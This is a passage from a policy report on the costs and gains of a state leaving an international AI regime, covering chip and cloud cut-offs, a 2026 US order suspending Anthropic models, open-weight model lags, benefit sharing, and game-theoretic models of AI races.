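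Russia would probably have fallen behind in AI anyway. The war has taken money that might have gone into AI, and many technical specialists have emigrated, according to a summary of a New York Times report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A Yandex executive has said Western companies invest 20 to 30 times as much in their models as Yandex does, according to the Russian regional news site ProKazan. Ukrainian drones also hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex in October 2026. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts the damage at 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity and the repair time at up to six months.

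The embargo probably hurt Russia's chances of building a leading model much more than its ordinary use of AI. But Russia had two large technology companies, and China kept publishing models that Russians could use. A small country that left a regime that included China would have neither advantage.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The first known American export control on a particular leading AI model came in June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strict safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to about 50 organisations looking for security flaws in software, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

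On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

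The order lasted eighteen days. The government lifted it on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. Anthropic was still trying to arrange access for its international partners when the order ended.

The cut-off did little damage, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's older models remained available. Key (2026) observes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that it would have been much worse if British companies and public services had already built the model into their systems. A government can evidently withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. This cut-off lasted only eighteen days and affected one new product, so it gives little idea of how much harm a permanent loss would do.

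Excluding one country would also be easier than excluding every foreign national. A provider can refuse accounts, payment cards and internet connections from that country, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with Russia. ProKazan reports that Russians can reach the two companies' services only by getting around the blocks. Such workarounds may be enough for a programmer working alone, but a bank can hardly depend on an account the provider may close at any time.

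The order also alarmed American allies. The European Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against partners, and the British government later ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays both reports from the Financial Times. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that Brussels would see the episode as support for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to keep Europe's access to important AI from depending on foreign governments. If fear of losing access leads members of an AI regime to build alternatives, they will have less to lose by leaving later.

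### How far open-weight models lag

The American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, because the software was freely available around the world. Solicitors Journal points out that a model such as Fable 5 is easier to control, since it runs on its developer's servers. But if a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can copy them, and neither the developer nor a government can get the copies back.

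A state that lost access to closed models could fall back on the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated that these were about a year behind the leading models in late 2024 and, using a different measure, about three months behind on average in October 2025. The Institute for Progress estimated a lag of 6.5 months for leading Chinese models, most of which are open-weight.

What a lag of this length costs depends on how quickly models become more useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of using the best available model doubles every year. For a lag of m months:

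**share of value lost = 1 − 2^(−m/12)**

A state using models three months behind the leading ones would lose 16 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. It would lose 31 per cent with a lag of 6.5 months and 50 per cent with a lag of a year. These shares stay the same from year to year as long as somebody keeps publishing better models with the same lag. A state that cannot buy chips, however, falls further behind its suppliers every year.

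The departing state would still need enough chips to run the open-weight models. Russia evidently has enough to meet a good deal of business demand, but a country that had rented nearly all its computing power might not.

A departing state would also need others to keep publishing open-weight models. An agreement to control dangerous AI would be hard to enforce if anyone could download a dangerous model, so the members might ban publication above some level of capability. If China joined the regime and complied, the supply of strong open-weight models could largely stop. The departing state would keep the models it had already copied. As with chips, its loss would then grow each year under Belfield's agreement and stay small under a stricter one such as MIRI's.

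An average lag can also hide a larger gap in a particular field. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its leading models, could reproduce the demonstration in the Amazon report. But Anthropic wanted to show that the report was unimportant, and it still claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The American and British assessment also found the newer Kimi K3 well behind in cyber capabilities. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports former White House adviser Dean Ball's point that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Lacking such a tool while attackers still had one would harm those governments much more than being 6.5 months behind in office software.

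### Safety research and test results

Most safety research is public. Researchers in universities, companies and government institutes publish methods for testing AI models, making them refuse dangerous requests and examining how they work. A state that left an AI regime could keep reading these papers. It might lose the chance to talk with the researchers, especially if the regime barred members' citizens from helping it, but it would lose little else.

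The unpublished material is more valuable to a government that is building powerful AI or defending against it. It includes the results of tests on models before release, details of methods for defeating safeguards, and reports of accidents that companies would rather keep quiet. Government testers may also get direct access to a model, sometimes without the safeguards ordinary users face.

The recent experience of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the leading government testers, suggests how easily a state could lose pre-release access to AI models. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June release. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and only vetted American organisations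 received the model at first. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it.

OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. By 25 September, however, there were reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its next models, and that the White House wanted American testers to go first (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Britain is a close American ally and had left no agreement, yet it could not rely on this access. Even as a member of a future regime, it might therefore have less access than its government would like. If the regime guaranteed members' testers access to new models, Britain would gain something it does not reliably have now, and would lose it by leaving.

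Governments currently share little of this material. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in 2024 promising to exchange information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, and their institutes have carried out several joint tests. A wider network of national institutes has also run joint tests, but it has published much of what it learned. The channel between the United States and China for reporting serious incidents was still not working in November. Anthropic has promised to tell the American government about significant ways around its safeguards and to provide its reports on attackers before publication, but this promise gives other governments no right to the same information.

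Members might not want to withhold safety information from a state that left. If that state were training a powerful model and the members knew of a fault that could make such models uncontrollable, withholding that information would endanger their own citizens too. Similarly, after 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, although Pakistan had built it outside the NPT. But the United States decided against sharing the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of American warheads.

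A departing state might receive similar treatment. Members would probably still warn it about dangerous faults but withhold test results that revealed how to build a stronger model or break into an existing one. Losing those results would hurt the departing state's developers and cyber defenders. But a threat to withhold the warnings would not be very believable, and a government considering exit could reasonably ignore it.

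### Money, machines and access as rewards

An AI regime could also promise its members a share of the wealth or capabilities that AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three forms of sharing. Rich states or companies could share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. They could provide access to finished AI systems, online or by publishing the systems' parameters. Or they could transfer money, perhaps from AI companies' profits or the taxes on them.

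Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying benefits to safety rules could encourage states to join international agreements. The same benefits could discourage states from leaving, if the remaining members can withdraw them. A payer can stop an annual payment, and a provider can close an online account. But a state keeps any open-weight model it has downloaded, and engineers who trained abroad keep their skills. A state could also go on using a donated data centre, but only until the chips failed or became outdated.

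Recipients have reason to dislike the benefits that are easiest to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, a particular problem for countries that want more control over their own technology. They also point out that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. At the time of their paper, versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries. If a regime offered members only what they could already buy, they would lose nothing extra by leaving, unless the regime also stopped companies from selling to non-members.

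Promises of future benefits are also hard to believe. Suppose a country agrees not to develop advanced AI in return for a tenth of the profits when other countries' systems become very profitable. It would give up its own chance now but be paid later, when the leading states may be so far ahead that they no longer need its cooperation. A new government in one of those states could also decide to keep the money. North Korea made a similar bargain in 1994, and the two power reactors it was promised were never finished, although it also bears much of the blame.

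A simple calculation illustrates how much this doubt matters. Let B be the annual payment and p the probability, each year, that the payments continue. Ignoring interest and inflation:

**expected value of the promise = B × p ÷ (1 − p)**

The promise is worth nine years of payments if p is 90 per cent, 2.3 years if p is 70 per cent, and one year if p is 50 per cent. A state that leaves loses only what it expected to receive, so a large promise that its government doubts may deter exit less than a modest one that it believes.

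Paying a state in advance would remove its doubt about being paid, but it could then keep the money and leave. Suppliers that gave away chips or published a model would face the same problem. Providing benefits in regular instalments would do more to hold a regime together, provided recipients trusted the institution paying them.

### The atomic energy agency's programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency has shared the benefits of nuclear technology for decades. Its technical cooperation programme provides equipment, experts and training for uses such as treating cancer, breeding crops and controlling insect pests. The agency asks its members for voluntary contributions of a little under €100 million a year, and the programme serves about 150 countries and territories. That averages about €650,000 a year for each, roughly the price of twenty Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2025. Some projects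 can matter greatly, such as a country's first radiotherapy machine, but few governments would change their security policy to keep that amount of aid.

The agency has withheld this help at least once. In March 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board suspended 22 of its 55 technical projects there. Iran kept enriching uranium. The loss was trivial compared with the sanctions, and the Iranian government plainly valued its nuclear programme more than the projects. Leaving the NPT would not in itself end a state's right to the agency's help, since Pakistan receives projects without ever having joined the treaty.

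An AI programme would have to be far larger to influence a state seriously considering leaving. Paying 150 countries €1 billion a year each would cost €150 billion a year, about 1,500 times what the agency asks for. Governments might find that money if AI made them much richer, but nobody can credibly promise it today.

### Who would want these benefits?

The poorest states would value shared benefits most because they need the money. But most of them cannot afford to train leading models with or without an agreement, so few would have a strong reason to leave even if there were no benefits to lose.

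The United States and China have the most to gain from unrestricted development, and they would pay for the shared benefits instead of receiving them. Dennis and colleagues name them as the main frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The Emirates could finance its own projects, so it would not stay in a regime for development aid, but guaranteed chips or access to closed models might interest it much more. India is a harder case because its large population could benefit from cheap AI, but it has a long history of resisting agreements that reserve a technology for others.

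Benefit sharing could still increase a powerful state's losses from leaving, by keeping other countries in the regime. A Chinese or Russian company that lost access to computing power would look for a data centre in a third country. If that country received enough from the regime that it enforced the rules, the company would have fewer places to go. In the accounting formula, payments to a small state would then raise q, the share of the loss that suppliers actually impose on a larger state that leaves. China might offer the same countries benefits of its own, perhaps through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

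The table assumes that the main supplier states stay in the regime and enforce the cut-off.

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | How soon would the loss be felt? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Yes, though front companies and suppliers outside the regime could provide some | Within days, or after a transition period of months | Data centres at home, if the state has enough chips |
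| Closed AI models | Yes, within hours | At once for services that depend on them | Open-weight models, probably 3 to 12 months behind while developers keep publishing |
| Published safety research | No | No loss | None needed |
| Restricted test results and testers' access | Yes, but members would have reason to share warnings of serious dangers | At the next important model release or incident | The state's own testing, on models it can obtain |
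| Shared money, equipment and training | Future payments and services, but not skills or equipment already delivered | At the next payment, or as equipment ages | The state's own budget, or another donor |

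## What would a state gain by leaving?

The gain from leaving (G in the accounting formula) might be larger for an AI regime than for an arms treaty, because a forbidden AI model could write software or help design medicines. Such a model might repay its cost many times over, while a forbidden missile earns nothing after it is built. If it did, the gain could outweigh the loss of chips, cloud services and closed models.

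### What states gained by leaving arms treaties

For the most part, arms are a drain on the states that build them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a calculation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the world's military spending in 2016 could instead have ended world poverty and raised research spending by half, with some left over for fighting malaria and HIV. A state that only wants to keep up with its rivals saves money when a treaty lets all of them build less.

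Governments have left arms treaties to get something they valued. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small missile attack, such as one from North Korea. After leaving the INF Treaty, it developed a ground launcher for Tomahawk missiles, and in 2024 it sent one to the Philippines, within range of China, which was never a party to the treaty. North Korea probably gained the most, because its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. It also sold nuclear expertise to Syria, helping it build a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

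Nobody can reliably measure these gains, but they show that G was not zero for arms treaties. A state that left an AI regime might gain income as well as military strength. But an AI system that its builders could not control might harm them as much as their enemies, a risk that missiles do not pose in the same way.

### Adding up the gain

These parts can be written as:

**G = B + pW − rD**

B is the extra commercial income from AI that the agreement forbids. W is what a lasting lead over its rivals would be worth to the state, and p is the chance that it gains one. The last term covers catastrophes such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system, where r is the added chance of one and D is the damage it would do to the state that left.

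Suppose B is 40, W is 500 and D is 1,000, in the same invented units as before. A state that leaves on its own has a 20 per cent chance of a lasting lead and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Its gain is 40 + (0.2 × 500) − (0.04 × 1,000) = 100, the figure used for G in the earlier examples.

If its main rival also leaves, the state is less likely to win the lead, and both may take more risks to get ahead. If p and r are both 10 per cent, G falls to 40 + 50 − 100 = −10. The rival also has a 10 per cent chance of winning the lasting lead, and if the state would lose 500 as a result, the total falls to −60. The table compares each outcome with the one in which both states stay in.

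| Who leaves | Extra income | Chance of own lead | Chance of rival's lead | Catastrophe | Total for this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state alone | 40 | 100 | 0 | −40 | 100 |
| Both | 40 | 50 | −50 | −100 | −60 |
| The rival alone | 0 | 0 | −100 | −40 | −140 |

With the same figures, the state gains 100 by leaving if its rival stays in, and loses 60 if its rival follows it out. If the rival will leave anyway, the state is 80 better off leaving too, although both would be better off if neither left.

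If either the United States or China left, the other would probably leave too, because it could use the notice period to prepare its own exit. A smaller state might leave without either of them following, but it would then have almost no chance of gaining a lasting lead.

### The extra income

Most of today's income from AI would not count towards B. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, members could keep running models trained before it took effect, including the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the training limit by mid-2025. They could also adapt those models using up to 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. The coalition's technical body could permit larger training runs for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A bank that answers customers' questions with an existing model could therefore keep doing so whether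 or not its government left.

The largest estimates of AI's value are a poor measure of what a state would gain by leaving. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which in 2023 attributed $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion of the total to older kinds of machine learning and data analysis. No proposed agreement would ban those. The remaining $6 trillion to $8 trillion was for generative AI, and members of an agreement could keep using models at least as good as those available when McKinsey made the estimate.

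Other economists expect much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its workers and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That would still be worth roughly $200 billion a year to an economy the size of the United States. A 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of Danish workers with official records. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but their earnings and recorded hours had not measurably changed. Both studies predate AI agents that can work alone for hours, so they may greatly understate what newer systems can do, but they suggest that a better model can take years to measurably raise national income.

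B could grow quickly if the regime lasted. If the best model that members could use stayed the same while better ones became possible, members would give up more income every year. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Investors evidently expect large returns from better models. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 projection that private investment in AI would reach $200 billion a year, and spending has since passed that.

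Those investors expect to sell to the whole world, however, and a state outside the regime might not be able to. Members could refuse to buy its AI services, which would leave it with its own market and any other countries that had stayed out. It would also need chips to serve its customers. A developer can finish a large training run in a few months, but every additional customer uses computing power for as long as the service runs. A shortage of chips is probably one reason Chinese firms earn so much less from AI than American ones. A chip embargo would therefore reduce B even if the departing state trained an excellent model.

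Company revenue is also a poor measure of what a government gains. A developer must first pay for chips and electricity, and a government may not control what the developer does with its success. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a government could find it harder to protect national security if one AI provider became too big to fail.

### Would a lead last?

The strategic case for leaving depends on the winner of the AI race keeping its advantage. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and predicted "complete dominance" for those who had it. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach artificial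 general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most or all human mental work.

If they are right, W could be larger than anything a state might lose by leaving. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the first state would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI improved too suddenly for rivals to catch up and the state could overcome their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, other states could build similar systems or interfere before the leader was far enough ahead.

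Current leads last only months, and distillation makes them shorter. CNAS (2026) quotes a US government memorandum of April 2026 that accuses organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models in this way. A state that left the regime would face the same problem if it sold access to its best model. It could keep the model secret to protect its lead, but would then earn much less from the model.

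A short lead could still become a lasting one if it helped the leader improve faster. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research institute RAND, simulated two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), with one starting between three months and two years ahead. In the simulation, better AI spreads more widely through the leader's economy, and wider use teaches its developers how to improve the technology. The extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower can imitate the leader, and the leader may run short of hardware.

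The gap tended to close in only about 20 per cent of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, however long the initial lead. Within twenty years the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the lead and how quickly investment responded. Sytsma drew the unknown quantities at random from very wide ranges, so these percentages depend heavily on which ranges he chose and are not estimates of p. He also assumed that AI could replace human workers completely and that its developers never lost control of it.

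In 96 per cent of the extreme outcomes, a technical lead in AI made the next improvement come faster. In almost all the rest, the leader pulled ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware. A state cut off from chips could not easily do that, so it would have to rely almost entirely on AI that could speed up its own improvement to gain a lasting lead. Sytsma also found that the follower can do more to close the gap by acting early, so the remaining members have a reason to respond at once when a state leaves.

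A state might want advanced AI even if it had no chance of a lasting lead. NIPP, an American security think tank, has published the view that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. A government that agreed might leave the regime just to avoid depending on others, as India stayed outside the NPT. The value of having its own AI also belongs in G, and p would not affect it.

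### When racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption behind a race to superintelligence, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing irrational. If one country is close to gaining that advantage, its nuclear-armed rivals have reason to attack its data centres first. The rivals might hold back if they didn't understand the advantage, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win the race. But a government races because it thinks its rivals do understand the advantage, and it could hardly hide a project of that size. If the rivals think they can still win, the race is close, so nobody has time to be careful.

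Espionage doesn't solve the problem. If rivals can steal the technology, the leader will not stay ahead, so p is low. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack, so r is high.

A country that avoided war would then have to control what it had built. Technology powerful enough to defeat other armies would also endanger its owner if it got out of control, which makes D enormous. Because a decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, the developers would have little time to check whether their safeguards still worked. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a working paper in which three political economists find a similar pressure among companies. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an American victory would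 probably not preserve the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. A ruler who expected to be one of those few people might count that concentration of power as a gain.

Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs for two states. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement and that verification could be far from perfect.

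That conclusion follows only if a state gains much more by holding back than by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival before it held back. If the lone racer got 11, no amount of confidence would justify holding back. The argument also applies less to a state with modest aims. A government that left to sell better software, or to improve its drones slightly, would give its rivals no reason to risk a nuclear war.

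Abraham and colleagues identify when one kind of race turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or hurry. Suppose the first to succeed gets 100 and the second gets 40. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first, but a country that hurries while the other is cautious has an 80 per cent chance. Hurrying thus adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of winning the extra 60, which is worth 18. If either country hurries, both bear the added risk of disaster.

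If that shared cost is below 18, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been cautious. If the cost is above 18, neither wants to hurry first, but each would still hurry if it expected the other to. The two reports therefore differ less in their logic than in their estimates of how large the shared danger is compared with the prize.

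Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China in a series of games. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Possible new superweapons and pre-emptive strikes make cooperation even harder. It becomes possible only when Root includes the growing danger to both countries from AI misuse or loss of control.

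Abraham and colleagues also consider the income that countries earn before anyone reaches AGI. An AI regime could raise that income for its members by reserving chips and cloud services for them. Suppose that the shared cost is 10, so that hurrying has a net advantage of 8, and that each country chooses a pace and keeps to it. For caution to be worthwhile, a country needs to earn about 0.9 more each year than it would by hurrying alone if the chance of someone reaching AGI is 10 per cent a year, and 8 more if the chance is 50 per cent. The benefits of membership would therefore have to be nine times larger when AGI seemed close than when it seemed distant.

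### How good the odds would have to be

Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose a different way to decide whether staying in is worthwhile. They study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed kind of security processor that would let an AI chip prove how someone had used it or refuse to run forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report, ask when two rival powers would keep to an agreement based on such chips. They set the value of the agreement to each power at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A power should break the agreement only if:

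**value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1**

They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A power would then need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning to expect more from racing than from the agreement. The table applies their formula to other values.

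| Value of winning | Chance of winning needed if catastrophe risk is 10% | Needed if catastrophe risk is 30% | Catastrophe risk at which even certain victory is not worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 80% |

The result depends almost entirely on the first column. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning at between 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 because they think states care less about expanding than about keeping what they have. The 10 per cent risk comes partly from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They raised the figure because they were considering a race without coordination.

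In the model, a state cheats in secret, builds up a lead and is then found out. A state that announced its exit would have no lead unless it had prepared in secret. Against an equally strong rival, its chance of winning would be about 50 per cent, which is too low to justify leaving in the first two rows and more than enough in the third. A lawful exit should therefore tempt a government less than cheating in secret.

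Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing the race is therefore worth even 0.3 instead of 0, a 50 per cent chance of a victory worth 2 becomes just enough to justify racing at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

In the same model, if the benefits of membership made the agreement worth a fifth more, the chance of winning needed in the middle row would rise from 56 to 67 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that was behind could offer such concessions to persuade the leader to join.

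### How the temptation changes over time

The calculation could change even if the agreement stayed the same. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that an AI capability usually becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, and people learn how others did it. In his framework, each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors want it than the authorities are willing to allow, and policing them may eventually become too expensive.

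Sytsma wrote about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy outsiders, but members of a regime could make the same comparison. Suppose a capability is worth 100 to a government and would cost it 800 to reproduce outside the agreement. If the cost halves every eight months, roughly the historical rate from algorithmic progress alone, it falls to 100 in two years. By then, even a government that joined sincerely might want to leave.

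Export controls and limits on cloud services raise the cost, so in Sytsma's framework they delay the problem without ending it. He recommends using the delay to build defences and to control whatever else someone would need to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, that could mean laboratory equipment and materials, which may stay scarce after the AI model becomes cheap.

Such defences would help an AI regime by reducing both the harm a departing state could do and what it could gain by threatening others. They would do little to reduce the commercial gain from leaving, because a company does not need a laboratory to sell better software.

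The effect of falling costs also depends on what the agreement permits. Under Belfield's proposal, a departing state could cheaply reproduce capabilities that its former partners had demonstrated. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody would demonstrate the most dangerous capabilities, and the ban on research would slow the fall in costs. However, a departing state could more easily overtake members that were not advancing.

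A state that left might not stay ahead for long. If the cost of leaving had fallen for one state, it would have fallen for others, and several could leave after the first. Each would then have a smaller chance of a lasting lead, and the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would rise.

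## Would the states that control the supply chain stay in and cut off a leaver?

A threat to cut off chips deters a government only if that government expects suppliers to carry it out. In the accounting formula, q is the share of the possible loss that suppliers impose, and in the first invented example a state gained more than it lost by leaving whenever q was below 0.75. q would be low if suppliers kept selling to a state that had left. Suppliers could also leave the regime themselves.

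### What it costs to enforce

A supplier state that refuses to sell to a departing state loses income and may face retaliation, while all the remaining members share the benefit. Its position is roughly:

**gain from enforcing = (value of the regime to the supplier × how much its own refusal improves the regime's chance of survival) − lost sales − cost of retaliation**

Suppose the regime is worth 50 to each supplier, and a supplier that refuses to sell to a leaver loses 10 in sales and 15 from retaliation. A state that is the only maker of a part might raise the regime's chance of survival by 80 percentage points if it refuses. It would gain 40 and lose 25, so it should enforce. One of ten countries that could resell or rent out finished chips might raise the chance by only 5 points. It would gain 2.5 and lose 25, so it would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. MIRI describes a similar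 problem with monitoring. Watching the states outside an agreement is expensive, particularly while few members share the work, so small countries may put off joining.

If four states each controlled an essential step in making new chips, any one of them could cut off a departing state's supply by refusing to take part. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one did would be 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). Chips that already exist are much harder to withhold, because a departing state needs only one willing seller. If ten countries had chips to resell or rent out, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of enforcing the ban, the chance that all ten did would be only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

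Real governments don't decide independently, though, and most would look to the United States first. A South Korean memory maker sells to Nvidia and has little say over who buys the finished chip, so the United States would have to do most of the enforcement against a state that imports chips.

Enforcement may cost little in lost sales while chips are scarce. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her reasoning holds as long as demand exceeds supply. If supply caught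 up, losing those customers would reduce Nvidia's revenue, and the company would presumably lobby harder for exemptions.

A lost customer may also go to a competitor and stay there. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia told investors in its annual report that its exclusion from China's data-centre market had helped competitors gain customers and developers. Nvidia was campaigning against the controls at the time, but the effect is plausible because programmers who have learned to use Huawei's chips can use them again on their next project. Huawei has few chips to spare for export now. Once it has more, any state the members have cut off will be a potential customer, so q would probably fall over time.

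According to Belfield, suppliers might enforce the regime anyway because states that regulate their own AI companies would not want to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no such rules. This motive is probably stronger in states with large AI companies than in the Netherlands or Taiwan, which earn money mainly by selling machines and chips to AI industries in other countries.

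### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its hold on mineral refining, which is not weakening. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures in which the top refiner's share, excluding rare earths, rose to 72 per cent in 2025.

The United States gave way to this kind of pressure in 2025. On 29 September BIS, the American export-control agency, introduced the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. After trade talks, each government suspended its measure for a year. The American rule had lasted six weeks, according to the dates in Swanson (2025), *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

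A smaller supplier state is more exposed. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, saying it feared the loss of important technology. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, where the company finishes most of its chips, and carmakers on several continents ran short. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China had begun to let exports resume. Although the dispute did not concern AI, Dutch ministers would surely remember it if a regime asked them to stop servicing lithography machines in China.

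The present truce on minerals is fragile. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that China has put off its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 2027, but its suspension of rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted with the November rule. On the same day, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their dependence on any single mineral supplier, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. New mines and refineries usually take years to build.

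China could use its minerals to protect itself or a state it wanted to support, and either would lower q. But if another state left and China stayed in, China could also withhold minerals from the leaver, which would raise q.

### American chip policy since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have tied access to chips to a ranking of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes three tiers. Eighteen close allies were in the top tier and could import chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. Most countries were in the middle tier, each with a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027, which it could raise by agreeing to security terms with Washington.

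The rule was partly a response to data centres in South-East Asia that served Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, saying that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal repeal came only in November 2026. The table lists this decision with the other changes, including the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal of that ban after three months.

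| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decides not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Looser |
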